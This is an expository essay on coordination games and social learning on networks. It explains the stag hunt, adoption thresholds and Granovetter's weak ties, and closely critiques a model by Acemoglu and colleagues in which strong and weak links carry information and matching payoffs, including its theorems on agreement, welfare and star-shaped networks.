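# Learning and coordination on networks with strong and weak links

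## Coordination games, networks and two kinds of links

Economists, sociologists and computer scientists study learning and coordination on networks, where people face the same choice, are unsure which option is better, and gain something from choosing as the people around them do. Examples are colleagues picking a program for their documents and friends deciding which messaging service to join. People in these situations also learn about the options partly from each other. The main question is when a whole population settles on one option, and whether that option is the better one.

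The answer depends on who is in contact with whom and what passes between them. We can use game theory to study people's wish to match each other's choices, and social network research to study the pattern of their contacts.

### The stag hunt

In economics, a game is any situation in which a player's payoff depends on others' actions as well as her own. In a two-action coordination game, two players each pick one of two actions, and each does best by matching the other. A player's best response is the action that gives her the highest payoff, given what the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. If players don't choose at random, a coordination game has two equilibria, one in which both pick the first action and one in which both pick the second.

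The standard example goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who would abandon a deer to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put numbers on it. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag takes two. One hunter's payoffs look like this:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **She hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **She hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

Each hunter's best response is to hunt whatever the other hunts. If the other hunts stag, she gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and if the other hunts hare, she gets 0 from stag and 3 from hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria.

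The first of these pays everyone more, which makes stag the payoff-dominant action. But stag is riskier. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so gives each action a 50% chance, expects 2 from stag (half of 4) and 3 from hare, so she hunts hare. Economists call the action with the higher expected payoff at these even odds risk-dominant. Here the risk-dominant action is hare, not stag.

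If a player expects the other to hunt stag with probability p, stag brings her 4p on average and hare brings 3, so stag is worth hunting only if p is at least 3/4. *Contagion* (Morris 2000) gives the general formula for this threshold. It is the loss from hunting stag when the other hunts hare (3 − 0 = 3), divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from hunting hare when the other hunts stag (4 − 3 = 1), which gives 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. An action is risk-dominant when its threshold is below one half.

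The same number applies to a player with many neighbours if she must choose one action for all of them and her payoff is the sum of what she earns from each, but it is now a share of neighbours instead of a probability. A hunter with four neighbours earns 12 from hunting hare whatever they do. If two of them hunt stag, she would earn only 8 by hunting stag too. If three do, she would earn 12 either way, and Morris settles such ties in favour of the new action. The adoption threshold is the smallest share of neighbours taking the new action that is enough for a player to adopt it, which for stag is 3/4.

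Real people do not reliably follow either standard. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier laboratory experiments, three of which included a game equivalent to Skyrms's apart from the scale of the payoffs. In that game, about 60 percent of choices were stag in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth, but sessions varied widely. By the eighth round, everyone hunted stag in at least one session and no one did in at least one other. Across all the games, people hunted stag more often where its threshold was lower. The threshold therefore indicates how hard an action is to establish, but it does not determine what a particular group will end up doing.

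### Networks

A network, or graph, is a set of points (here, people) and a set of links between pairs of them. Two linked people are neighbours, and a person's degree is the number of links she has.

An office has two teams of four. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev all work with one another, as do Ed, Fay, Gus and Hal. Ann also knows Ed slightly. A person's degree is their number of links, so Ann's is 4 and Ben's is 3. A component is a set of people connected to one another by paths of links, with no link leading out of the set. The whole office is one component, but without the link between Ann and Ed it would be two. A strong component is defined the same way using only strong links, which are ties of frequent contact. The link between Ann and Ed is weak, so each team is a strong component.

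A person's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of their neighbours who know each other. Ann has four neighbours, who make six pairs. Three of those pairs (Ben and Cara, Ben and Dev, Cara and Dev) know each other, so her clustering coefficient is 1/2. Ben's is 1, since all his neighbours know each other.

The link between Ann and Ed is a long tie because they have no neighbour in common. In *Strong and Weak Ties*, a chapter of their textbook on networks, Easley and Kleinberg (2010) call such a link a local bridge and define its span as the distance between the two people if the link were removed. If Dev and Hal knew each other, Ann could still reach Ed in three steps without the link, through Dev and then Hal, so the span would be 3. In fact there is no other route between Ann and Ed, so their link is a bridge in the full sense.

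### Learning from reports

Skyrms's hunters know every payoff, but in most of the work on learning, the agents (economists' word for the people making the choices) do not. Which action is better depends on an uncertain state of the world, and each agent has a belief about that state that she revises as evidence comes in. A Bayesian agent multiplies her odds on one answer over another by how likely the evidence would be if the first were true, divided by how likely it would be if the second were true.

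Suppose Ann thinks a new program is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, so her odds are 1 to 1. Ben tries both and recommends the new one, and Ann knows that his tests are right three times in four. He is three times as likely to recommend the new program if it is better than if it is worse (3/4 against 1/4), so her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If Cara runs an equally reliable test of her own and agrees, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If Cara's test favors the old program instead, Ann's odds return to 1 to 1.

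But suppose Cara has tested nothing and is repeating what Ben told her. Then her recommendation adds no information, and Ann should stay at 75 percent. This will happen a lot in a team where everyone talks to everyone.

### Why news comes through acquaintances

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, built a theory of social networks on this sort of redundancy. He defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the tie, how much they confide in each other and what they do for each other. He hypothesized that the stronger the tie between two people, the more of their friends they have in common.

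Part of the reason is that close friends spend a lot of time together. If Ann spends 60 percent of her time with Ben and 40 percent with Cara, and these times are independent, then all three are together 24 percent of the time, so Ben and Cara are very likely to meet. Close friends also tend to resemble each other, so two of Ann's close friends will probably get on. And having two close friends who dislike each other is a strain.

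Granovetter then deliberately exaggerates the hypothesis by assuming that whenever someone has strong ties to two people, those two have at least a weak tie to each other. Suppose the link between Ann and Ed were strong. Ann has a strong tie to Ben, so Ben and Ed would have to know each other. That would create a second route from Ann to Ed, through Ben, so Ann and Ed's link would not be a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is rare outside very small groups. The links that join one circle to another are therefore weak, and news from outside the circle has to come through them. Easley and Kleinberg prove the same result for long ties in general. They grant that the assumption is too extreme to hold for everyone in a large network, but defend it by comparing it to ignoring air resistance in physics, since the conclusion still holds approximately.

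The best-known evidence comes from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Granovetter asked those who had heard of the job through a personal contact how often they saw that contact at the time. Of 54 people, 16.7 percent said at least twice a week, 55.6 percent said less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 27.8 percent said once a year or less. Some had heard of the job from people they had almost forgotten existed.

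These figures are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so most job news might come from acquaintances even if every tie were equally useful. Granovetter credits this objection to Donald Light and concedes that it can't be settled without data on how many acquaintances people have. Granovetter also cites a study of 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school that avoids the problem. Each pupil ranked eight friends. Anatol Rapoport and William Horvath started from small random groups of pupils and followed only their first and second choices, then the first and second choices of those pupils, and so on until no new names appeared. They then did the same with second and third choices, and with each later pair. First and second choices led to the fewest people, and seventh and eighth choices to the most. This is good evidence that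 weak ties reach more people, but the study did not examine whether people passed on news through them. In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, Watts calls Granovetter's article almost entirely qualitative and suspects that many people who cite it have not read it closely.

On this argument, weak ties offer reach and speed. Granovetter notes that if people never tired of repeating a rumour, nearly everyone would eventually hear it through ties of any kind.

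### What a link can carry

So far the argument is about how people hear of things. Granovetter also suggested that people with many weak ties are the best placed to spread a risky or unpopular innovation. That is a bigger claim, because people can hear about an innovation without adopting it.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, distinguish two reasons to copy one's neighbours. The first is that their choices are informative. Most Iowa farmers who adopted hybrid seed corn in the twentieth century first heard of it from salesmen, but their neighbours' experience convinced them to plant it. A farmer's own harvest did not depend on which seed the neighbours had planted. The second reason is that making the same choice is directly beneficial. A fax machine was of little use to people whose friends did not have one, even if they knew that it worked.

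A person's payoff can be split into a material payoff and a matching payoff. The material payoff depends only on whether her action suits the state of the world, such as whether the seed grows or the program works well. The matching payoff grows with the number of linked neighbours who choose as she does. A link can carry information, a matching payoff, or both.

In the office example, Ann's team uses an old program and Ed's team uses a new one, which is better. Ann exchanges files with her three teammates all day, so those links carry both information and a payoff from matching. She meets Ed now and then in the canteen but never shares files with him, so that link carries only information. Suppose choosing the better program is worth 1 and matching one more neighbour is worth τ (tau) = 0.6.

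Ed completely convinces Ann that the new program is better. If she switches alone, she gains 1 but gives up 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so she stays with the old one. More evidence can't change her decision, because she is already certain. Yet her whole team would be better off if they all switched, since each of them would get 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 instead of 1.8.

This resembles the stag hunt, except that matching is worth the same on either program. An agent who thought each teammate equally likely to use either would therefore pick the better one, so the new program is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The only difficulty is that nobody wants to switch first. The adoption threshold is low. Once one teammate has switched, Ann gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 from the new program and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from the old one, so she switches too.

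With fewer teammates, evidence can be enough to make someone switch alone. A person who shares files with just one colleague gives up 0.6 by doing so. If she believes with probability p that the new program is better, her expected material gain from switching is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. After one favourable report of the kind described earlier, p is 75 percent and the expected gain is 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so she stays with the old program. After a second independent report, p is 90 percent and the expected gain is 0.8, so she switches.

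Rewarding people for matching also makes learning harder, because their actions become weaker evidence of what they believe. Suppose Fay, on Ed's team, notices that all four members of Ann's team still use the old program. She might reasonably conclude that they had tried both programs and preferred the old one, but each of them may know that the new one is better and keep using the old one to match the other three.

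Theorists differ in what they assume each kind of link carries. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023), the leading model with both kinds of link, follows the pattern of Ann's office: Bayesian agents get fast information and a matching payoff along strong links, and only occasional information along weak ones. Other arrangements are just as easy to find. Ann may have to use the file format of a client she hardly speaks to, which gives her a reason to match but almost no information. A friend in another trade may tell her all about a program but never send her a file, so she gets information without a reason to match.

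Nothing guarantees that the office will agree, either. If Ann's team uses the old program and Ed's uses the new one, no one gains by switching alone, so the split is an equilibrium. All eight using the old program would also be an equilibrium, even if everyone knew it was a worse one.

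## A model with strong and weak links: who ends up choosing alike

Whether Ann's office ends up split or united depends on where everyone starts, how news reaches them and who moves first. Acemoglu and colleagues specify all three in a model where the better action changes from time to time. They circulated it in 2023. The May 2024 revision keeps the assumptions and the results about who chooses alike, but drops one worked example and adds a comparison of clustered networks.

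### The assumptions

There are two actions, 0 and 1. Everyone starts on action 0 and thinks the two are equally likely to be better. At each moment, an agent's payoff is

R + τ × (number of strong neighbours choosing the same action),

where R is the material payoff. R is always exactly 1 higher for the better action than for the other. With τ = 0.4, being on the better action is therefore worth as much as two and a half matching neighbours.

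Payoff shocks occur at random times, on average λ (lambda) times per unit of time. At each shock, a fair coin toss determines which action is better until the next shock, so on average half of the shocks leave the better action unchanged. Nobody observes the shocks themselves.

Through a strong link, an agent immediately sees everything her neighbour does and earns. Weak links carry information only when activated. A single random clock for the whole network ticks on average γ (gamma) times per unit of time, and each tick activates one weak link. The two people it joins see each other's current action and payoff. The link then stays inactive until another random clock, with rate φ (phi), ticks.

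The γ clock picks only among rested weak links between people choosing different actions, so no weak link is used when everyone chooses the same action. Acemoglu and colleagues liken this rule to gossip, but they assume it mainly because it simplifies the proofs. The rest period prevents the clock from picking the same link repeatedly while the others go unused.

If everyone takes the same action, only a mistake can introduce the other one. These mistakes, called trembles, happen at rate ε, again for the population as a whole, and each one makes a randomly chosen agent take the action she did not intend. Acemoglu and colleagues assume ε is far smaller than λ and γ, so the better action changes much more often than people make mistakes.

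Agents are Bayesian but short-sighted. Each picks the action with the highest expected immediate payoff, given what her neighbours are doing, and never tries an action just to learn from it. The agents are in a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium when each agent's choice is best given her beliefs and the others' choices.

### Why nobody switches without news

An agent gets news in three ways: one of her weak links becomes active, a strong neighbour takes a different action from hers, or she trembles herself. Each time she sees the payoffs of both actions, so she knows for certain which is better. Neighbours who take different actions don't have the trouble Fay had in interpreting the choices of Ann's team, because they see each other's payoffs as well as actions.

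The news an agent receives does not include her own payoff, which requires an unstated assumption. If the better action always had a payoff of 1 and the worse one 0, every agent could tell from her own payoff which action was better. The model fixes only the gap between the two payoffs, so their levels must vary in a way that keeps an agent's payoff from revealing the better action. For example, a program might seem slow because it is the worse one or because every program is slow that day.

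Suppose an agent learns at time T that action 1 is better and then hears nothing until time t. If no shock has occurred since T, action 1 is certainly still better. If one or more have occurred, the last coin toss makes it better with probability 1/2. The chance of no shock is e^(−λ(t − T)), so her belief in action 1 is

e^(−λ(t − T)) × 1 + (1 − e^(−λ(t − T))) × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/2 × e^(−λ(t − T)).

With λ = 1, her belief is 0.68 one unit of time after she was certain, 0.57 after two and 0.52 after three. It approaches 1/2 but never crosses it, a result Acemoglu and colleagues call Lemma 1. The expected material gain from staying on action 1 is twice the belief minus 1, or e^(−λ(t − T)). This is 0.37 after one unit of time and is always positive, so old news always has some value.

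In the example that Acemoglu and colleagues included in 2023 and later dropped, this formula mistakenly uses e^(−λt), which measures time from the start of the model. It should use e^(−λ(t − T)), which measures time from the last news. With the mistake, an agent who learned the truth at time 10 would lose nearly all her confidence at once. The appendix has the correct exponent.

The 0.68 is a minimum, because the formula leaves out what the agent can infer from her neighbours' behaviour. If the other action had become better, one of them might have found out and switched. None has, so her own action is a little more likely to be the better one than the formula implies. Acemoglu and colleagues do not calculate how much this adds. Their integral for the combined belief can't be right as printed, since it gives a belief near zero just after the agent was certain. But Lemma 1 requires only that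 seeing no neighbour switch never makes the current action less likely to be the better one.

By Lemma 2, agents change their actions only when news arrives. The printed proof relies on beliefs not jumping between pieces of news. That isn't quite enough, because a belief could also drift past the point where the agent wants to switch. But while there is no news, all her strong neighbours are taking the same action as she is, since a neighbour taking a different one would be news. She therefore has a reason to stay, which is to match them. If she thinks her action is the better one, she has a second reason to stay. If she thinks it is the worse one and keeps it only to match, her confidence in the other action is fading, so she is less and less tempted to switch.

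### The adoption threshold for the better action

Since all news is conclusive, an agent who is thinking of switching knows which action is better. She has d strong neighbours, and a share x of them are on the better action. She gets 1 + τxd from the better action and τ(1 − x)d from the worse one. The better action is at least as good for her if

1 + τxd ≥ τ(1 − x)d, which means x ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2τd).

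The right-hand side is the adoption threshold for the better action. It is always below one half, so the better action is risk-dominant. The threshold rises with τ and d because the material gain stays at 1, while the value of matching all her neighbours is τd. In Ann's team of four, d = 3 and τ = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.22 and a single teammate's switch was enough to move Ann.

When τd is 1 or less, the threshold is zero or negative, and an agent who learns which action is better will take it even if none of her neighbours has. When τd is above 1, she will take it only if enough of her neighbours have.

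### When a strong component acts as one

Theorem 1, the main result about who chooses alike, has two parts. Let d_max be the largest number of strong links anyone has and d_min the smallest.

- If τ ≤ 1/d_max, everyone in a strong component takes the same action.
- If τ > 1/d_min, everyone stays on the starting action for good.

Every agent is willing to go first under the first condition, because it makes all their thresholds zero or less. The second condition makes all the thresholds positive, so no agent is willing to go first.

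The first part holds because two strong neighbours cannot go on choosing different actions. Each sees what the other earns, so both know which action is better. The one on the worse action would gain 1 from the better action itself. At most d − 1 of her neighbours are on her current action and at least one is on the other, so switching lowers her payoff from matching by at most τ(d − 2). This is less than 1, so she switches. The same argument applies to every strong link, so the whole component settles on one action. Since strong links work without delay, a tremble can break the agreement only for an instant.

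In the office example, τ = 0.3 and everyone starts on the old program. Gus opens the new one by mistake, and it is better. By going back he would lose 1 and regain only 0.9, so he stays. His three teammates see this and switch too. The teams now differ, so the weak link between Ann and Ed can become active, and at the next tick of the γ clock Ann sees how Ed is doing. She switches, giving up 0.9 to gain 1, and her team follows. All eight now use the new program, so the weak link has no further effect.

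Gus had the hardest decision because he switched first and gave up a match with all three teammates, worth 0.9. The first teammate to follow him had two colleagues on the old program and one on the new, and so lost only 0.3 in matching by switching. In general, the first mover gives up τd and a follower gives up at most τ(d − 2). If τ is between 1/d and 1/(d − 2), nobody will switch first, although anyone would switch after a teammate did. With three teammates this range runs from 1/3 to 1, which includes Ann's team at τ = 0.6.

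For the second part of the theorem, we set τ back to 0.6. Gus makes the same mistake and finds the same better program, but now matching his teammates is worth more to him than using the better program, so he goes back to the old one. His teammates saw his payoff from the new program, so all four know that it is better, but none of them switches.

This depends on Gus correcting his mistake before anyone reacts to it. In the proof, the neighbours' actions stay fixed while the agent who trembled reconsiders. If Gus stayed on the new program long enough for Hal to respond, Hal would join him, Gus would then want to stay, and the others would follow. A single lingering mistake fails to change anyone else's choice only when τ is above 1/(d − 2). So for moderate values of τ, the lock-in results as much from the model's timing assumption as from people's wish to match.

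#### Agreement without any wish to match

The first part of Theorem 1 holds even when τ = 0 and nobody cares what anyone else does. If two strong neighbours choose different actions, both can see which of them is doing better and both want to take that neighbour's action, so information alone makes them agree. We therefore can't conclude that people in a close-knit group want to conform just because they all behave alike.

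Teammates can choose alike without having identical beliefs. If an acquaintance shows Ann that the program she already uses is still the better one, she becomes certain, but her choice doesn't change, so her teammates learn nothing. Their belief that it is better may have fallen to 0.68 while hers is 1. They all still choose it, because all their beliefs are above one half.

#### When some people have many more links than others

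If everyone has the same number of strong links, every value of τ falls under one part of the theorem or the other. Otherwise, neither part covers values between 1/d_max and 1/d_min.

For example, a manager might have strong links to ten assistants who have no other strong links. Here d_max is 10 and d_min is 1, so with τ = 0.5 neither part applies. An assistant who discovers a better program gains 1 and gives up 0.5 by switching, so he switches. The manager would get 1.5 by joining him but gets 4.5 by staying with the other nine, so she stays, although she can see every day that the new program is better. The other nine see only her, so they learn nothing. Her threshold is 0.4, so she becomes indifferent if three more assistants make the same discovery separately before the next shock. If ties go to the better action, she then switches and the remaining six follow.

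This example also shows why the first condition has to be about the best-connected agent. The printed proof has 1/d_min where the theorem has 1/d_max. If that weaker condition were enough, the manager and her assistant would have to agree, but they disagree in this example.

#### Short-sighted agents

A patient agent might try the other action just to find out whether it has become better. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that nobody will do this if the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one period later, is below τd_min/(2 + τd_max). They note that this limit can be close to 1, which would cover very patient agents. That requires a large τ. If τ ≤ 1/d_max, the limit is at most 1/3, and at τ = 0 it is zero. So in the cases where a strong component acts on news, the proof covers only very impatient agents. More patient ones might still choose not to experiment, but the theorem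 does not guarantee it.

### A split that lasts but cannot begin

Suppose each team in the office hires a fifth member, Ivy in Ann's team and Jon in Ed's. Ann and Ed also start working closely together, so their link becomes strong. The office is now two cliques of five (groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else) joined by one strong link. Ann and Ed have five strong links each, and the other eight people have four each. Let τ = 0.4.

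Suppose Ed's team already uses the new, better program and Ann's team uses the old one. Ann gets 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from the old program and would get 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from the new one, so she keeps the old one. In general, someone on the worse action keeps it if the neighbours who match her outnumber the others by at least 1/τ, which is 2.5 here. The difference is 4 − 1 = 3 for Ann and 4 for each of her teammates, so they all keep the old program. Nobody on Ed's team wants to switch either, because they have the better program and each match at least four people.

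So the split persists, even though all ten people are in one strong component, and no payoff shock ends it. If the old program becomes the better one, Ed is in the position Ann was in, and by the same calculation he does not switch.

But the split can't arise if all ten start on the old program, because anyone who left alone would gain 1 and give up at least 1.6. The second part of Theorem 1 applies here, since 0.4 is more than 1/4. The theorem describes what happens after a uniform start, not every equilibrium. With the same people, links and payoffs, the office can stay split or united for good, depending only on where it began.

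What happens at other values of τ follows from the same comparisons, if ties go to the better action:

| τ | All ten start on the worse program, and one of them hears from an outside acquaintance that the other is better | The teams start on different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | All ten switch | All ten end up on the better program |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.25 | All ten switch, unless the one who hears is Ann or Ed | All ten end up on the better program |
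| Above 0.25, up to 1/3 | Nobody switches | All ten end up on the better program |
| Above 1/3 | Nobody switches | The split lasts |

In the third row, nobody will lead but everyone will follow. A split can last only when τ is above 1/(d_max − 2), because otherwise anyone who sees a neighbour doing better will follow.

Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point with a network of two halves, also at τ = 2/5. The left half takes action 1 and the right half takes action 0, and this is an equilibrium although strong links connect everyone. They conclude that a high enough τ can maintain diversity within a strongly connected network. The example doesn't show that a high τ can also produce diversity. If everyone has at least three strong links, τ = 2/5 is above 1/d_min, and a population that starts on one action never leaves it. A split could only begin with someone who has one or two strong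 links and can switch actions alone, as the assistants could.

Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, give a general test for whether a split can last. In their model, every link carries a payoff for matching, and there is nothing to learn. An action can survive in one group and nowhere else if everyone in the group has at least the threshold share of their neighbours inside it, and everyone outside has less than that share of their neighbours in it. The first condition is Morris's definition of a cohesive group.

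The paper's model gives everyone the same threshold. In the office, thresholds vary with degree, but the test is the same. At τ = 0.4, the threshold for the better program is 0.25 for Ann and Ed and 0.19 for everyone else. When Ed's team has the better program, each member has at least 4/5 of their neighbours inside the team. Ann has 1/5 of her neighbours there, just below her threshold of 0.25, and her teammates have none.

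Jackson and Storms also consider people who adopt once a fixed number of neighbours have done so. If one neighbour is enough, everyone in a component always behaves alike, but if it takes two or more, a component can split. At τ = 0.4, most people in the office need one neighbour using the better program before they adopt it, but Ann and Ed need two, so the program stops spreading only at the link between them.

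### Deciding together

In the models so far, everyone decides alone, but Reich (2026), in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, lets some groups decide jointly. In this model too, links give people a payoff for matching their neighbours but carry no information. If people can only decide alone, nobody adopts the new technology unless someone from outside starts the process. A group that can decide jointly will adopt if more than the threshold share of each member's neighbours would then have adopted.

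Ann's team could leave the old program in the same way at τ = 0.4. Once they know that the new program is better, Ben, Cara and Dev can agree to switch together. Each then gets 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 instead of 1.6. Switching alone or in a pair would not be enough, since each person would get at most 1.4. Ivy and Ann then follow the three, but Ed does not, because four of his five neighbours are still on the old program.

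Reich's example has two groups of four. Everyone has three links inside their group and one outside it, and only the first group can decide jointly. A technology with a threshold of 3/10 spreads through the first group and stops there, because only 1/4 of each second-group member's neighbours use it. A technology with a threshold of 7/10 also spreads through the first group, because 3/4 of each member's neighbours are in that group.

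Reich then shifts some link weight from within the groups to between them, so that two people in each group have only 5/8 of their connections inside it. The low-threshold technology now reaches all eight people, but the high-threshold one reaches nobody, because 5/8 is too small a share for those two people to join their group in adopting it. Reich proves that, in general, close-knit groups hinder the spread of technologies that are useful even when few contacts have them and help the spread of those that are useful only when most contacts do.

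## When the state changes: what weak links add

An office that has settled on the better program may have the worse one after the next payoff shock. Acemoglu and colleagues also use their model to calculate how often people are right over many shocks. Strong links still carry immediate information and a matching payoff, while weak links carry only occasional information. τ is at most 1/d_max unless a higher value is mentioned, so each strong component acts as one.

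### Counting who is right

Acemoglu and colleagues define a network's long-run average welfare as the average share of people taking the better action, measured just before each payoff shock. Shocks come at random times that don't depend on what anyone is doing, so the moments before them are a fair sample of all moments. The measure leaves out matching payoffs.

Someone who never changes her action is right half the time, because of the coin tosses. A society that learns nothing therefore has welfare of 1/2, and the maximum is 1.

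To calculate welfare, Acemoglu and colleagues follow the network from shock to shock. At each shock they record everyone's action, which action is better, and which weak links are ready for use. These records are the states of a Markov chain, because the chances of each next record depend only on the current one. In the long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state. By Theorem 2, welfare is the average share of people taking the better action, with each state weighted by its share of the time. The office of two teams and one weak link has 2⁸ × 2 × 2 = 1,024 conceivable states, but only 16 of them matter, because everyone on a team takes the same action.

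The assumptions also give a shorter way to calculate welfare, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not use. Call the time between two shocks a period. Whatever people are doing when a period starts, on average half of them are right, because the coin is fair. During the period they switch only to the better action, apart from mistakes that they correct at once. So welfare is 1/2 plus the average share of people who switch to the better action in a period.

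### Strong links alone

Suppose all eight people in the office belong to one strong component. They all use the same program, and at the start of a period it is the worse one with probability 1/2. They find this out only if someone opens the other program by mistake before the next shock. Mistakes happen at rate ε and shocks at rate λ, so a mistake comes first with probability q = ε/(λ + ε). Then everyone switches. The average share of people who switch in a period is q/2, so welfare is

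1/2 + ε/(2(λ + ε)).

No network without weak links can do better than this (Theorem 3). If λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.505. In an office where shocks come once a year and someone makes a mistake once a century, people would use the better program 50.5 percent of the time. Networks with several separate strong components do even worse, because people in one component learn nothing from a mistake in another.

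Everyone in the office immediately hears what anyone else discovers, but there is nothing to discover while they all use the same program.

The limit is this low partly because ε is the rate of mistakes for the whole society, whatever its size. If each of 100 people made mistakes at rate 0.01, there would be one mistake per period on average, and welfare could reach 0.75. With 1,000 people, it could reach 0.95. So the theorem puts a low limit on a large society's welfare only if its members very rarely take the other action by mistake.

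If τ is above 1/d_min, even mistakes don't help. Everyone stays on the starting action, and welfare is exactly 1/2. Adding weak links between these people would change nothing, since none would ever become active.

### Replacing strong links with weak ones

Slower communication would leave some people on the other action for longer. Acemoglu and colleagues test whether this helps, using two agents who have either a strong link or a weak link that needs no rest. With the strong link, welfare is (1 + q)/2, as above.

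With the weak link, the two agents disagree for some share η (eta) of the time, and then exactly one of them is right. Both are wrong at the end of a period only if they agreed at its start, the coin toss went against them and no mistake came in time. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability (1 + q)/2, just like the strongly linked pair. Averaging over both situations gives a welfare of

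(1 + q(1 − η))/2.

Welfare is slightly lower than with the strong link. With λ = γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agents disagree about 0.5 percent of the time, and welfare falls from 0.50495 to 0.50493. The same formula applies to Ann's and Ed's teams, because the two teams are the same size and each acts as a single agent.

The 2024 version adds a comparison between two networks of k equal-sized cliques, one joined by strong links and the other by weak links. (This is the latest version, and Acemoglu (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, still lists it as a working paper.) The network with strong links is a single strong component, so Theorem 3 applies. For the network with weak links, Acemoglu and colleagues start with half the cliques on each action and let k grow without limit, so that this division hardly changes. They assume that ε is much smaller than γ, and γ much smaller than λ. They conclude that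 welfare exceeds 1/2 by an amount on the order of γ/(γ + λ), the chance that a weak link becomes active in a period. This gain is much larger than the gain from trembles in the network with strong links.

This overstates the gain, because an active weak link informs only one clique, or 1/k of the population. On average, at most γ/λ links become active in a period, so the gain is at most about γ/(λk), which goes to zero as k grows. With 20 cliques, γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, this bound is about 0.005. The strongly linked network gets the same gain from trembles alone if ε = 0.01.

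Using fewer cliques does not help, because then the disagreement doesn't last. Suppose there are three, and a mistake has just put one of them on the better action. Next, either a weak link is active and brings over a second clique, or the better action changes and the other two cliques become right. Either way, two cliques are now right. From there, an active weak link would end the disagreement, and a change would take the network back to one right clique. So the network has one right clique as often as it has two, and each situation lasts equally long on average. While the cliques disagree, half of them are therefore right on average, just as with two agents.

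The same is true for any number of equal cliques, so the two-agent formula applies to all of them, and the weakly linked network always does slightly worse in the long run. The comparison assumes that weak links need no rest. Rest periods might reverse the result by making disagreement last longer.

### Islands of different sizes

Weak links would add more if one piece of news could move more people. In what Acemoglu and colleagues call an island network, weak links join strong components that can differ in size. Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on the welfare of such networks.

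The proof sorts the network's states into three kinds: everyone is right, everyone is wrong, or people disagree. Let p be the probability that people who disagree at one shock are all on the better action at the next. If people agree, they start to disagree only when the coin toss goes against them and a mistake follows in time, which has probability q/2. In the long run disagreement must begin as often as it ends, so ηp = (1 − η)q/2, and the share of time spent in disagreement is

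η = q/(q + 2p) = 1/(1 + 2p + 2pλ/ε).

Welfare is at most the share of time when everyone is right, plus η times an upper limit on the share of people who are right during disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues get that upper limit by adding 1/2 to the share of people living on the largest islands, counting as many islands as there are active weak links in an average period (γ/λ, rounded up).

Suppose there are islands of 60, 30 and 10 people, and γ/λ = 1. The limit on the share who are right during disagreement is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, or 110 percent of the population. The limit mistakenly adds the whole of the largest island, although its people are already right half the time.

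Suppose the 60 take one action and the remaining 40 take the other. If γ = λ, a weak link has a 1/2 chance of becoming active before the next shock.

- If the 60 are wrong, one active link is enough to inform them all. On average 70 people are right at the end of the period.
- If the 40 are wrong, one active link informs at most 30 of them, and two are needed for everyone. On average at most 77.5 people are right at the end.

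The average of the two is just under 74 people, and no other division of the islands does better.

The limit on overall welfare is informative once p exceeds 0.1ε/λ, when it falls below 1. With λ = 1 and ε = p = 0.01, for example, it is 0.70. But simply assuming that everyone is right whenever people disagree gives a tighter limit of 0.67. This simpler limit is tighter whenever the islands counted hold more than half the population.

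Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless use the proposition to argue that most people should live on the largest islands. They also argue that the islands should rarely all agree, and that weak links should be active often enough to spread news but not so often that every island hears it in the same period. This advice is reasonable, but it has to be justified by how the network works, because the limit is uninformative for the networks they recommend.

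### The star

Under Theorem 4, the recommended network is a star. Most people belong to one large strong component, the core. Everyone else is a leaf, with no strong links and a single weak link to someone in the core.

Suppose a firm has 900 people in its head office and 100 consultants who work alone, each of whom occasionally talks to someone at head office. Let γ = 10 and λ = 1, and assume that plenty of consultants on each program have rested links.

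Weak links become active only between people on different programs, so if a shock leaves head office on the worse program, the next weak link to become active must join it to a consultant on the better one. That one conversation switches all 900 people at head office to the better program. The chance of such a conversation before the next shock is 10/11, so head office is on the better program at the end of about 95 percent of periods. Further conversations then switch the remaining consultants one at a time. At the end of a period, about 60 percent of consultants and about 92 percent of the whole firm are on the better program.

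Because there are so many consultants, head office can learn quickly while each consultant learns slowly. About ten conversations take place each period, but each consultant takes part in one only about every ten periods. Some consultants are therefore still using the option that was better several shocks ago, which is useful when that option becomes better again.

No leaf experiments deliberately, although Acemoglu and colleagues describe the leaves as doing the experimenting. By Lemma 1, each leaf thinks her own action is probably the better one. The firm benefits from having people with outdated information, though they are right less often than their colleagues and have no matching payoffs.

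#### Why no other network does better

Theorem 4 applies in the limit where ε goes to 0 and φ, the rate at which used weak links recover, goes to either 0 or infinity. In that limit, for any network there is a star with the same number of people and at least as high welfare.

Suppose first that weak links need no rest. Each active link then moves exactly one more strong component to the better action, whatever the shape of the network. Networks with the same number of components therefore have, on average, the same number on the better action, and the shape affects only which ones they are. Welfare is highest if the component that is right most often, the core, holds as many people as possible, which leaves one person in each of the others. Each of these people should be linked directly to the core, forming a star, so that the first active link is enough to bring it news. In a chain, the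 news might have to pass through several people first.

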